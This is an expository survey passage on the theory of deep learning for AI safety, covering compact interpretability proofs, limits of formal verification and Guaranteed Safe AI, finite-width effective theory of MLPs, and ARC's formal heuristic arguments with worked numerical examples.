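Competition tools don't use any knowledge of what a network has learned. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, asked whether someone with that knowledge could write a shorter proof that covers all inputs instead of a small region. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out from a network's weights which algorithm it carries out. The team trained 151 very small transformers, each with a single attention layer, to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. The models were right 99.92% of the time on average. There are only 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, so the team could also compute the exact accuracy by trying them all.

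The models attend more to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to. A number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it. The team turned this explanation into 102 proof strategies. Each strategy uses the model's weights to compute a guaranteed lower bound on its true accuracy.

| Proof strategy | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
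| Check inputs with at most three distinct numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also use the pattern of attention | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, without one correction | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The second strategy uses the fact that an attention layer outputs a weighted average of its inputs. A mixture of distracting numbers therefore cannot do more harm than the worst single distractor, so the proof needs to consider only the largest number, the last number and one distractor. This cuts the computation by a factor of about four million and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. The next reduction in computation is only sixteenfold and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by another 25 points.

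The correction in the last two rows addresses the same difficulty as the two-neuron example. To save time, the proof bounds the minimum of a sum f(x, y) + g(y, z) from below by minimizing each term separately, which lets y take a different value in each term. If g depends mostly on y, the correction averages g over z and moves that average into the first term, leaving only a small remainder in the second. This doubles the guarantee with about the same amount of computation.

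Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs required more understanding of the model. Proofs of equal length gave tighter bounds for models that the explanation fit more closely. This gives interpretability researchers a numerical test of whether an explanation is good, which they had lacked. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method for that purpose and cites two later papers that use it.

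The obstacle was noise. The matrix that sets the attention is a product of several others, and one pattern, about 620 times as strong as the next, describes it almost completely. Replacing the whole product with this pattern causes little error, but multiplying out the product takes a lot of computation, so the team tried simplifying each factor first. This introduces a small error in every factor, and unless it is known how these errors combine, the proof has to allow for the worst case. The resulting limit on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guaranteed accuracy worthless. Similarly, a thousand errors of size 1 with random signs typically add up to about 32, but a proof has to allow for 1,000 if the signs are unknown.

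This problem arose with only one layer and four numbers. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many networks there is no short explanation for why the errors don't build up.

### Proving that nothing is there

ARC supported this work and concluded from it that provable guarantees for large networks are unworkable in the long run, because a proof must account for every way the parts of a network might interact, including interactions that do not affect the behaviour in question. Each interaction adds an error term that the proof has to bound in the worst case.

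ARC gives the example of an image network in which one neuron detects curves and feeds a later, better curve detector. The weights between them show clearly what the second neuron does. To prove it, one would also have to show that no other neuron acts as an "anti-curve detector" and cancels the signal. Interpretability researchers assume there is no such neuron unless somebody points one out. Mathematicians similarly haven't proved that each digit makes up a tenth of the decimal expansion of π, though there is no sign of a pattern that would prevent it. ARC therefore prefers heuristic arguments, in which one can presume the absence of structure without proving it.

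ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny networks for testing explanations, shows how quickly exact analysis becomes hard. One network with 10 weights picks out the smaller of two numbers. ARC's researchers divided the possible inputs into regions where the network is linear, checked each region, and derived an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. But the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. The researchers more or less understand a network with 32 weights, but despite substantial effort, they do not fully understand one with 432 weights whose task is to find the second largest of ten numbers.

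Verifiers can handle 138 million weights, while ARC has not got past 432, because verifiers have an easier task. A verifier only has to show that nothing goes wrong near one image, and most neurons do not switch on or off in so small a region. ARC wants to account for the network's accuracy over all its inputs, which is closer to what a useful safety guarantee would have to do.

ARC's diagnosis is a judgement from experience, and nobody has shown that large networks must be hard to prove things about. The digits of π are fixed, but developers choose how to build a network and could build one with fewer stray interactions, for instance by limiting how much the output may change when the input changes slightly. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* argues that this remedy does not suit language models, because such limits become more pessimistic with every layer and prevent attention from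 focusing sharply on one token. Training for verifiability does work on small image networks, with the loss of accuracy given above. It is not known whether anyone can do it for a capable language model.

### The running network

A proof usually concerns a network that computes with exact real numbers, but the deployed network runs on a computer that rounds. Because of rounding, adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result slightly, and graphics processors often vary the order. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found that networks could violate properties that verifiers had reported as proven, because the verifiers did not account for rounding. More careful verifiers now allow for rounding in their own calculations, but Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) prove in *No Soundness in the Real World* that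 a verifier can still be right about the exact network and wrong about the deployed one. They also built networks that behave differently once deployed. They conclude that verification must include the hardware and software on which a network runs.

The competition organizers had the same problem when checking counterexamples, because an input very close to the limit of a property may violate it on one machine and satisfy it on another. Since 2026 they have run every claimed counterexample in one fixed software environment. This makes the results reproducible, but they acknowledge that the results still depend on that environment. The problem seems solvable in principle. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic, whose rounding error one can bound, and a developer who controls the hardware could also fix the order of operations. Either change would probably make a large model slower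 to run.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

The discrepancy between a model and reality can be much larger than rounding error when the property to be proved concerns an AI system's effects on the world. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose to prove such properties with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and how uncertain those effects are. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a certificate that others can check, showing that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or that the probability of a violation is below some limit.

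This approach could avoid the difficulties that ARC describes, because the verifier need not analyse a large network. It could instead check each plan or program that the network proposes and block those it cannot certify, even if the network itself is opaque. The guarantee would still depend on the world model and the specification, and an error in either can make a valid certificate useless.

Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, thinks the world model cannot be accurate enough for this. A proof is about symbols, and it applies to physical things only as far as the model matches them. Engineers have good models of bridges and circuits, but the threats that worry people most involve biology and human behaviour, where models are poor. Proving that a DNA sequence is harmless, for example, would require predicting how human bodies respond to it. Even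 a good model would need accurate measurements of the starting conditions, which are often impossible to get. Anyone with a copy of a program can recheck a proof about it, but someone has to keep inspecting a physical machine to know that a proof about it still applies.

Proponents accept that the guarantee is only as good as the world model. They mainly answer that the model can be cautious without being complete. It may leave many outcomes open, provided that what really happens is among them, much as an engineer designs a bridge for a range of loads without predicting the traffic. They also favour systems simple enough to reason about. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, had already suggested hardware that runs a program only if it comes with a proof that it obeys certain rules. Proponents also reply that testing relies on assumptions about the world too, and that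 a written model at least lets critics see them. They expect AI systems to do much of the modelling and proving, and the two-month development of Vibecheck suggests that the proving, at least, is getting easier.

These replies are convincing for a chip, a power grid or a factory robot, where the possible effects are limited and physics describes them well. They are much weaker for Dickson's DNA example. A world model cautious enough to include every way a body might respond would include fatal responses to almost any sequence. The verifier could therefore certify almost nothing, just as widening an interval keeps a bound valid but makes it prove less.

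## The case for physicists' effective theories

A verifier widens its bounds until they are certain to hold, but physicists usually accept a formula that may be slightly wrong, provided it gives a definite number to compare with a measurement. Simon and thirteen colleagues argue that the physicists' approach is starting to produce a real theory of deep learning. Roberts and Yaida, who developed their approach with the mathematician Boris Hanin, work out such a theory in detail for deep MLPs.

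### Learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues call their programme learning mechanics because it treats training as a kind of motion. The weights of a network are a point in a space with one dimension per weight, and the gradient pushes this point much as a force pushes an object. Because nobody can follow hundreds of billions of weights one by one, the theory describes aggregate quantities such as the test loss. It aims to predict them accurately in the typical case, even if it cannot bound them in the worst case.

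The programme rests on five lines of evidence. One is that theorists can solve some simplified networks exactly. Take a network with only two weights, which multiplies its input by a and then by b, and train it to multiply by s. If the loss is (s − ab)²/2, the learning rate is very small and a = b at the start, the product u = ab changes at the rate

du/dt = 2u(s − u).

The product grows slowly while it is near zero, then quickly, and levels off at the target s. Starting from 0.001, it takes 0.46 units of time to get halfway to a target of 10, but 3.45 units for a target of 1. A deep linear network has many neurons but no nonlinearity. Saxe and colleagues showed in 2014 that it behaves like a collection of such pairs if its starting weights line up with the task and its inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance. It therefore learns the strongest patterns in the data first. Ordinary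 networks also tend to learn simple functions before complicated ones, although nobody has a general solution for how these networks learn.

Limits such as infinite width provide more evidence, because a network often becomes easier to describe as it grows. Physicists likewise derive the ideal gas law for an infinite number of particles, and it still works for the air in a tyre. Experimenters have also found simple laws, including scaling laws for the test loss and the behaviour of gradient descent at the edge of stability. Theorists can explain some of these laws. In the two-weight network, for example, a² − b² stays constant during training, and symmetries in ReLU networks lead to similar conserved quantities.

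Theorists have also learned how some of the settings developers choose depend on each other. If a developer doubles both the learning rate and the number of examples in each update, and halves the number of updates, training follows nearly the same path. Maximal update parameterization (µP) gives similar rules for adjusting settings when a network's width changes.

The last line of evidence is that very different systems often behave alike. Image generators with different architectures produce nearly identical pictures when they start from the same random noise. Language models and vision models also seem to represent their inputs in more similar ways as they improve, but Simon and colleagues acknowledge that this result depends heavily on how one measures similarity.

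They want the finished theory to meet seven requirements: it should be fundamental, mathematical, predictive, comprehensive, intuitive, useful and humble. By "humble" they mean that it must include a statement of where it breaks down, as every branch of physics does. This is harder than it sounds, because although readers can tell where a theorem applies from its listed assumptions, users of an effective theory have to find its limits by experiment or by calculating the size of what it leaves out. Roberts and Yaida's theory is a good test because they did this calculation.

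### Signals in a very wide network

Their calculation begins before training, with random weights. Let z be the number that enters a neuron's nonlinearity φ. In each layer after the first,

z = b + Σ w φ(z′),

where the sum runs over the n neurons of the previous layer, z′ is the corresponding number for each of them, w is a weight and b is a constant called the bias. (The networks in the earlier examples had no biases.) The biases and weights are independent Gaussian random numbers with mean zero. The variance of a bias is C_b and the variance of a weight is C_W/n. Dividing by n keeps the sum from growing just because the layer is wide.

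Fix one input and consider the first layer. The value z of each neuron is a sum of Gaussian weights multiplied by fixed numbers, so it is exactly Gaussian. In the second layer, z is still Gaussian if we hold the first layer fixed, but its variance now depends on the signals that the first layer happens to produce:

variance = C_b + C_W × (average of φ(z′)² over the n neurons).

This average differs from one random network to another. As n grows, the law of large numbers makes it settle at its expected value, and every network then has the same variance. The second layer becomes Gaussian too, and the argument repeats for each layer after it. Writing K for the variance in one layer, the theory at infinite width reduces to a rule for the next:

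K(next) = C_b + C_W × E[φ(z)²],

where E means the average over a Gaussian z with mean zero and variance K. A single number per layer replaces thousands of weights.

For ReLU the average is easy to find. Half of the Gaussian is negative and contributes nothing, while the other half contributes half of the variance. So E[φ(z)²] = K/2, and

K(next) = C_b + (C_W/2) K.

With no biases, each layer multiplies the variance by C_W/2. If C_W = 1, the variance halves at every layer and is about 10¹⁵ times smaller after 50 layers. If C_W = 3, it grows by half at every layer and is more than 600 million times larger after 50 layers. The variance stays constant only if C_W = 2. Roberts and Yaida call this setting critical, by analogy with a substance at a phase transition.

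A useful network must also keep different inputs apart, so they apply a similar test to the difference between two nearby inputs, which should neither explode nor vanish with depth. The same condition determines whether gradients explode or vanish on their way back through the layers, which would make training very difficult. For ReLU, both tests give C_W = 2 and C_b = 0. Practitioners were already using these values successfully, under the name Kaiming initialization, before the theory explained why they work. Even at criticality, the squared distance between two inputs of the same size eventually falls as 1/depth² in a very deep ReLU network, though this is far slower than exponential decay.

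For other nonlinearities the two tests give different conditions, and sometimes no setting satisfies both. The sigmoid, an S-shaped function once a standard choice, would need a bias variance of −4, which is impossible. Softplus, a smoothed version of ReLU, fails at every setting. The hyperbolic tangent (tanh) passes both tests with C_W = 1 and C_b = 0.

Roberts and Yaida use this analysis to advise against sigmoid and softplus in deep networks. They also consider GELU and SWISH, two other smooth relatives of ReLU, inferior to ReLU itself. GPT-2 and many other transformers nevertheless use GELU. An analysis of random MLPs can show which networks will have trouble starting to train, but the best activation function for a transformer also depends on much else.

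### The correction for finite width

Real layers have a finite number of neurons, so the average of φ(z′)² varies from network to network. The size of this variation follows from the same kind of Gaussian average. For ReLU, φ(z)² has mean K/2, and its square has mean 3K²/2 (half of 3K², the average of z⁴ for a Gaussian). The variance of φ(z)² is therefore

3K²/2 − K²/4 = 5K²/4.

Averaging over n independent neurons divides this variance by n, and multiplying by C_W = 2 multiplies it by 4. One layer therefore adds a variance of 5K²/n to the squared size of the signal, or 5/n relative to K².

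The variations accumulate with depth. If the signal in one layer happens to be 10% too strong, every later layer starts from a signal that is 10% too strong, and adds its own random error. Nothing pulls the signal back, because at the critical setting each layer preserves whatever size it receives. To first order in 1/n, the relative variance after L layers is

5L/n.

Roberts and Yaida get the same result by a more general method, tracking the connected four-point correlator. This fourth-order cumulant is zero for a Gaussian, so it measures how far the distribution is from Gaussian. For ReLU, their formula is 5(ℓ − 1)/n in layer ℓ. The factor is ℓ − 1 because the variation only begins in the second layer.

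For tanh, the coefficient is 2/3 instead of 5, but the variation still grows in proportion to depth divided by width. Finite width also slightly shifts the best starting weights for tanh, from C_W = 1 to 1 + 2/(3n). ReLU needs no such adjustment, because the average squared signal over many networks stays exactly the same and only the spread around it grows.

This spread also makes the neurons in a layer depend on each other. The previous layer sets the same random variance for all of them, so if one neuron has an unusually strong signal, the others probably do too. This dependence disappears at infinite width. Roberts and Yaida call such dependencies interactions, as physicists do for particles, and argue that they are what allows their networks to learn new representations.

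### Where the expansion fails

The formula can be used to calculate how wide a network of a given depth must be to keep the relative variance small. A network with 10 layers of 1,000 ReLU neurons has a relative variance of about 0.05, so the squared signal in a single network typically differs from the average by about 22%, the square root of 0.05. With 100 layers of the same width, the relative variance is about 0.5 and the typical difference is about 70%. The 100 layers would have to be 10,000 neurons wide to bring the difference back to 22%.

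Roberts and Yaida distinguish three cases by the ratio of depth to width. When the ratio is close to zero, the infinite-width limit is accurate, but they don't consider such a network truly deep. When it is small but not negligible, the first correction in 1/width describes the network well. When it is much larger than 1, random networks differ so much from one another that no simple description covers them. They estimate that their expansion stops being valid roughly where the depth equals the width.

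For the size of the signal in a critical ReLU network, we can check this limit exactly. Doubling the input to a ReLU doubles its output, so each layer simply multiplies the squared signal by an independent random factor with mean 1 and variance 5/n. Multiplying L such factors gives a relative variance of exactly

(1 + 5/n)^L − 1.

The first-order formula keeps only the first term of this expression. At a width of 1,000 the two compare as follows.

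| Layers | First-order formula | Exact value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.051 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| 200 | 1 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 146 |

The formula is very accurate for 10 layers, too low by almost a quarter for 100, and useless for 1,000. So the book's rough limit is too loose for ReLU. The expansion is in powers of 5L/n, so a careful user would start to distrust the first-order formula at around 100 layers, a tenth of the width. For tanh the coefficient is smaller, so 100 layers of 1,000 neurons give a relative variance of about 0.07.

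The exact calculation also shows that the average becomes misleading in very deep networks. With 1,000 layers of 1,000 neurons, the average squared signal still equals its starting value, but a typical network has only about 8% of it. A few networks with enormous signals raise the average, so a single initialized network will almost certainly have a much weaker signal than average. Roberts and Yaida give this as a reason for calculating the spread, since practitioners normally train only one network.

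The ratio of depth to width works a little like the Reynolds number, which engineers calculate from a fluid's speed and viscosity and the width of the pipe. They use it to predict whether the flow will be smooth or turbulent, although nobody can predict the path of a turbulent fluid in detail. Simon and colleagues make this comparison for network settings in general. They also list the ratio of width to depth among the cases in which the order of two limits matters. The network becomes Gaussian if the width goes to infinity first, but if width and depth go to infinity together, the result depends on the ratio between them.

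Most networks in use have small ratios of depth to width. For example, the first-order formula gives a relative variance of about 0.08 for ARC's MLPs with four intermediate layers of 256 neurons, if they start at the critical setting. But the formula applies only to plain MLPs. Most modern networks, including transformers, have residual connections, which add the input of a block of layers to its output. The signal can bypass each block, so the random factors no longer multiply in the same way. Roberts and Yaida find that residual connections allow deeper networks for a given width, and that their methods still describe networks with these connections.

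### From random weights to trained ones

So far nothing has been trained, and most people care only about trained networks. Roberts and Yaida write the output of the trained network as a series around its starting weights:

f(trained) = f + (change in weights) × f′ + ½ (change in weights)² × f″ + …

Here f′ and f″ are the first and second derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. In general the series has infinitely many terms, all of them random because the starting weights are random. The change in the weights also depends on every detail of training.

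At infinite width, all terms after f′ vanish. The network is then linear in its weights, the neural tangent kernel stays fixed, and an exact formula gives the outcome of training. This is the lazy regime of the convergence proofs, and it has the same defect: the internal representations never change. The formula also implies that the trained network does not depend on the learning algorithm, which contradicts experiment.

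The first correction in 1/n brings in f″ and the third derivative, while all higher derivatives contribute only at order 1/n² or smaller. With this correction, the kernel can change during training, the representations adapt to the data, and the result depends on the algorithm. The distribution of trained networks is still nearly Gaussian, and Roberts and Yaida can calculate it. Keeping three derivatives instead of infinitely many simplifies the problem greatly, but it depends on the network being wide.

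They say they checked all these formulas experimentally, but they print none of the experiments, because readers can easily do the same and would learn little from a plot of two overlapping curves. That is fair enough for the formulas about random networks, which anyone can test with a few lines of code, but less satisfying for trained networks. The only reason to believe an effective theory is that it agrees with measurement, and readers would want to see how well that agreement holds as networks get deeper or train for longer. Simon and colleagues ask that experiments unambiguously verify every major development.

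Theorists can also choose which infinite limit to start from. Dividing the output layer's weights by the square root of the width gives the lazy limit. Dividing them by the width instead makes the initial output so small that the other weights have to move a long way to fit the data, and the network learns features even at infinite width. Theorists call this the rich regime.

Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment that shows the difference in a finite network. They trained a network with one layer of 200 ReLU neurons to imitate a network with three neurons, and changed only the constant that multiplies its output between runs. With a constant of 0.1, the neurons' weights grew a lot and lined up with the directions of the three target neurons. With a constant of 30, the weights hardly moved, though the loss still fell.

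The importance of finite width for feature learning depends on which infinite-width limit a theory starts from. Roberts and Yaida start from the lazy limit, which has no feature learning, and finite width adds it as a small correction. In the rich limit, it is already present. Simon and colleagues report a common belief among theorists that most practical networks roughly approximate infinite ones, as a grid of points approximates a continuous fluid. They call this the Discretization Hypothesis. It implies that finite size normally saves computation but makes performance somewhat worse. The hypothesis would be false if finite size gave a general benefit that nothing else could provide. Feature learning is not such a benefit, because infinite networks in the rich limit also learn features.

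The rich limit is much harder to solve. The 1/n expansion gives explicit formulas for deep networks, but it needs more care when training changes the representations a lot. Roberts and Yaida themselves note that the series needs more terms as the weights move further from where they started.

### The sceptics

Many researchers doubt that a theory of this kind can explain modern AI systems. The simplest reason is that capable people have looked for a theory of deep learning for decades without finding one. Simon and colleagues reply that the present systems are new, that some of their regularities became visible only with the growth of the last few years, and that many more people now work on the problem. They add that major sciences usually took several decades to develop. These are reasons to keep trying, but they do little to show that the attempt will succeed. Experiments on neural networks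 cost little, and researchers can measure every variable. That seems a better reason for optimism than the history of other sciences.

Another doubt is that the systems theorists understand, such as random MLPs and linear networks, are very primitive next to the large language models that people use. Simon and colleagues accept that a theory of whole language models will take a long time, but they expect partial theories to be useful in the meantime. They point to rules for scaling hyperparameters, some optimizers, and methods for tracing a model's behaviour to its training data. Critical initialization is a similar result about one part of training, and it is useful without any account of what the network goes on to learn.

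Some critics think that theorists are studying the wrong thing and that the explanation lies in the data. The random-label experiments of Zhang and colleagues partly support this view, because changing only the labels destroyed generalization. One commentator went further in 2026 and argued that current theory is already sophisticated yet explains little about the best models, which suggests that the missing complexity is in the data.

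An explanation must also account for the learning method, since a method with no tendency to prefer some functions over others could not generalize from any data. Simon and colleagues want both a theory of the structure in data and a theory of how networks learn it. They admit that the theory of data structure barely exists. Natural images and texts share some statistical regularities, but nobody can yet predict from a dataset and an architecture how fast the loss will fall as a model grows.

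Another objection is that people care about what a model does, and a theory of weights and gradients is too far removed from that. Simon and colleagues respond by comparing the study of AI to the natural sciences. Learning mechanics would be the physics of neural networks, mechanistic interpretability their biology, and the study of a model's capabilities, personality and goals their psychology. Each would support the next. For instance, interpretability researchers often assume that a network stores each concept as a direction in the space of its internal signals, and that only a few concepts are active at once. A theory of training might show when these assumptions hold. The comparison is appealing, but it concedes much of the objection, since psychologists rarely learn much about a patient from physics.

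Finally, AI systems might work out the theory before people do. Simon and colleagues answer that theory is already useful, that experts will probably make the breakthroughs together with AI, and that people who want to oversee AI systems need a theory they can understand. Their forecast about experts could easily be wrong. The point about oversight holds either way, because a theory that only an AI system understands would not help anyone check that system.

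These replies did not convince everyone. Sceptical reviewers in 2026 found the paper a valuable survey but thought its title was too ambitious. They argued that the programme has mostly explained facts experimenters already knew, and that engineers who train language models have made little use of it. They saw the rules for scaling hyperparameters as the main exception, but said one could find even those by trial and error or from a simple model with linear layers. Kaiming initialization supports their complaint, because practitioners were using it before the theory explained it. But the complaint is partly unfair. A formula that explains a known recipe can also show where the recipe will fail, and nobody could have learned from the recipe alone that a ReLU network with 100 layers of 1,000 neurons varies far more than one with 10 such layers.

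The reviewers' other criticism, which matters more for safety, is that learning mechanics describes what training typically produces and is not meant to identify which algorithm a particular network has learned. It would give little help to an auditor who suspects that one model behaves badly in rare situations. Simon and colleagues do not claim otherwise, and leave the analysis of individual networks mainly to interpretability. They hope to give interpretability firmer foundations, but for now it relies largely on human judgement and has few mathematical laws of its own.

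## The case for formal heuristic arguments

ARC wants a way to analyse individual networks that is more exact than human judgement and less demanding than proof. Christiano and colleagues start from number theory, where mathematicians already reason in roughly this way without written rules.

### Counting twin primes

Twin primes are pairs such as 11 and 13 that differ by 2. Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many. However, about one number in ln x is prime near a large number x, so the presumption of independence gives

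P(x and x + 2 are both prime) ≈ 1/ln x × 1/ln x = 1/(ln x)².

For quantities in general, this default takes the form

E[XY] = E[X] E[Y],

where E means the average. Adding up 1/(ln x)² for every x from 2 to a million gives an estimate of 6,247 twin prime pairs.

The two events are not independent. Every prime above 2 is odd, so if x is prime then x + 2 is odd too, and an odd number is twice as likely to be prime as a number picked at random. This doubles the estimate. Divisibility by 3 then lowers it by a quarter. A prime above 3 leaves a remainder of 1 or 2 when divided by 3, and if the remainder is 1, then x + 2 is divisible by 3. So x + 2 is not divisible by 3 only half the time, compared with two thirds of the time for an ordinary number. Each larger prime also lowers the estimate, but by less.

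| Connections taken into account | Estimated pairs up to a million |
|---|---|
| None | 6,247 |
| Both numbers are odd | 12,494 |
| Also divisibility by 3 | 9,370 |
| Also divisibility by 5 | 8,785 |
| Also divisibility by 7 | 8,541 |
| All primes | 8,248 |
| Actual count | 8,169 |

The final estimate is within 1% of the true count. The oddness correction is valid, but on its own it more than doubles the error. Christiano and colleagues accept that a good argument would sometimes make even an ideal estimator less accurate.

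The default can also fail completely. The only primes of the form x and x + 1 are 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. But the default again gives 6,247 such pairs up to a million and, with probability 1, infinitely many overall.

A less obvious failure involves the equation a³ + b³ = c³. If the cubes are treated as scattered at random, the equation almost certainly has solutions in positive whole numbers, with about three up to a million. A search up to a million finds none, which is only mildly surprising because the estimate gives that outcome a probability of about 5%. However, an algebraic identity turns any solution into a larger one, and every large solution must come from a smaller one in this way. So if there are no small solutions, there are none at all, and the estimated probability that a solution exists drops from 1 to 0. Mathematicians found this argument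 centuries before Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem.

Such failures seem to be rare. The same reasoning predicts that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ has infinitely many solutions, very thinly spread. Euler conjectured in 1769 that it had none, and Noam Elkies proved him wrong in 1988. Christiano and colleagues sampled Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75% of the conjectures. They warn against taking this figure too seriously, since without formal rules they had to judge for themselves what was convincing.

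### What a heuristic estimator must do

A heuristic estimator G takes a precisely defined quantity Y and a set of arguments Π, and returns a number, written G(Y | Π). The estimator does not search for arguments itself.

The Alignment Research Center's *Research update* from 2024 gives a simple example. Let Y be the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101 through √120. With no arguments, each of the twenty digits should count as 4.5, the average of 0 to 9, so the estimate is 90. Computing the sixth digit of √101, which is 5, should raise the estimate to 90.5. The sixth digit of √102 is 4, which brings the estimate back to 90. After all twenty calculations, the estimate is exact.

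Christiano and colleagues list several properties an estimator should have. Its estimate of a sum should equal the sum of its estimates. Given a proof that a quantity is at least zero, the estimator must not return a negative estimate, whatever other arguments it receives. Repeating arguments, reordering them or adding irrelevant ones should not change the estimate. When no argument connects X and Y, the estimate of XY should be the product of the estimates of X and Y.

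Simple estimators violate these requirements, even though the requirements sound modest. One such estimator always returns the midpoint between the best proven lower and upper bounds. Suppose A and B are each 0 or 1, and nobody can prove anything else about them. Exactly one of the four products AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B) equals 1, so they add up to 1. The estimator gives each product 1/2, so its estimates add up to 2.

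A harder problem is how to extend the presumption of independence to quantities about which something is already known. Take three quantities X, Y and Z with mean 0 and variance 1. X and Z each have a correlation of 0.9 with Y, and nobody has calculated the correlation between X and Z. Multiplying out the square gives

E[(X − 2Y + Z)²] = 6 − 4(0.9) − 4(0.9) + 2 E[XZ] = −1.2 + 2 E[XZ].

If the estimator sets the unknown E[XZ] to zero, it estimates the average of a square as −1.2, which is impossible. A better default is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, because X and Z both follow Y closely, and this gives an estimate of 0.42. Efficient methods find such defaults in simple cases, but Christiano and colleagues have none for more complicated correlations. Cumulant propagation, the best candidate they describe, also produces negative estimates for squares. Replacing every negative estimate with zero would discard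 information and break the rule for sums. In 2022 they knew of no estimator that met all their requirements.

### Formal rules in place of physical judgement

Physicists routinely use the presumption of independence. Suppose fifteen billiard balls start at random places on the left half of a frictionless table, moving in random directions. What is the chance that most of them are on the left half twenty seconds later? The exact state of the table takes 60 numbers to describe. If we treat the balls as independent at every moment, we only need to follow the probability distribution of a single ball, whose state takes four numbers to describe. The answer is almost exactly 50%, and the same calculation would work for 10²⁰ gas molecules.

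The calculation leaves out at least one pattern. If all the balls move almost parallel to the dividing line and start far enough apart, they never collide or cross the line. This is very unlikely, but after a long time it accounts for most of the remaining bias towards the left half.

A physicist would judge from experience whether the omission matters, and check the answer against a simulation. Christiano and colleagues want a fixed program to make that judgement instead. It would take the derivation and the objection and return a revised estimate, using rules that anyone could inspect. Two people who entered the same arguments would get the same number, and could disagree only about whether an argument was missing. Roberts and Yaida's readers can check the algebra mechanically, but they need physical judgement and experiment to tell whether the first correction in 1/width describes a particular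 trained network.

For now, this difference is more in aims than in practice, because the fixed program does not exist. People who write heuristic arguments about networks decide for themselves which correlations to include. The arguments can still be useful. ARC wrote one for the small transformer that Gross and colleagues studied, which finds the largest of four numbers. The argument approximates the error terms that their proofs had to bound, and its estimates are much closer to the true accuracy than the guarantees are.

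### Errors that an estimator cannot predict

Since nobody can yet write down a good estimator, ARC has looked for further properties that one should have. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) proposes that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. The idea comes from the law of iterated expectations in probability theory, which says that the average of tomorrow's forecasts, given what the forecaster knows today, equals today's forecast. For example, if a weather forecaster puts the chance of rain on Saturday at 30% today but expects to put it at 50% tomorrow, she should put it at 50% now.

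For heuristic estimators, the corresponding property is

G( G(Y | Π) | Π′ ) = G(Y | Π′),

where Π′ is a part of the larger set of arguments Π. In the example with square roots, an estimator that knows only the digit of √101 estimates Y as 90.5. If we ask it what it would answer after also learning the digit of √102, it should again return 90.5. A stronger property, error orthogonality, requires that the error also be uncorrelated with any other estimate the estimator could make from those arguments. For instance, if its estimates of Y were usually too low whenever its estimate of some other quantity X was high, it could use X to correct them.

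Both properties are subjective. They constrain the estimator's estimates of its own outputs, so an estimator might satisfy them and still be wrong about everything else. ARC therefore also tried an objective version, in which the errors must average out over a known collection of problems. It tested this version on two tasks, estimating the average product of correlated Gaussian variables and estimating the permanent of a matrix (a sum similar to the determinant, but without the minus signs). Both tasks presented obstacles even with small, simple sets of arguments. ARC rejected the objective version and left open how to formalize the principle.

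### Who chooses the arguments

Unlike a proof, a heuristic argument can be more or less reliable depending on who supplies it. Suppose Y is the sum of 10,000 numbers, each +1 or −1 with no visible pattern. The estimate starts at 0, and the true sum is probably within 200 of that. Someone who wants a high estimate can compute the whole list and then present only the roughly 5,000 entries that equal +1. Each value presented is correct, yet the estimate rises to about 5,000.

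Letting an opponent reply does not solve this problem. Suppose instead that a third of the numbers are +2 and the rest are −1, so the expected total is still zero. If two debaters take turns, and one reveals a +2 each time while the other can only answer with a −1, the estimate is 100 too high after a hundred exchanges. Christiano and colleagues also construct quantities with proven upper and lower limits where selected arguments can push the estimate back and forth between those limits forever.

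They reply that an estimate is reasonable given its arguments if nobody selected those arguments to mislead. Otherwise, a reader has to consider how the arguments were selected, which the proposed estimators cannot do. They also think the problem affects only badly behaved quantities, and acknowledge that it would call the whole project into question if it affected arbitrary ones.

This limitation seems serious for safety. A company that wants to release a model has a motive to present only the arguments that lower the model's estimated failure rate. Somebody independent would therefore have to search for the missing arguments, because checking the ones presented is not enough.

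### Surprise accounting

ARC plans to have a computer search for explanations, which requires a measure of how good an explanation is. Its proposed method, surprise accounting, measures surprise in bits. An event of probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, so a fair coin landing heads has a surprise of 1 bit.

ARC illustrates the method with a small logic circuit that takes eight true-or-false inputs. Both halves of the circuit use all eight, and a final OR gate combines their results. The circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of inputs. With no explanation, each output is like a coin flip and carries one bit of surprise, for a total of 256 bits.

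One partial explanation is that the last gate is an OR gate, which outputs TRUE three quarters of the time on random inputs. Stating this takes 1 bit, because the gate could equally have been an AND. Each output now has a surprise of log₂(4/3), or about 0.415 bits, and the 256 outputs add up to 106.25 bits. A fuller explanation is that the NOT gates in the two halves follow a matching pattern, and wherever one half has an AND gate the other has an OR. One half is therefore the exact negation of the other, so the final OR gate always outputs TRUE.

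| Explanation | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The third row hardly improves on the second, because describing the pattern of NOT gates takes almost as many bits as it saves. The pattern becomes useful only when combined with the other one, so an automatic search might well abandon it too early.

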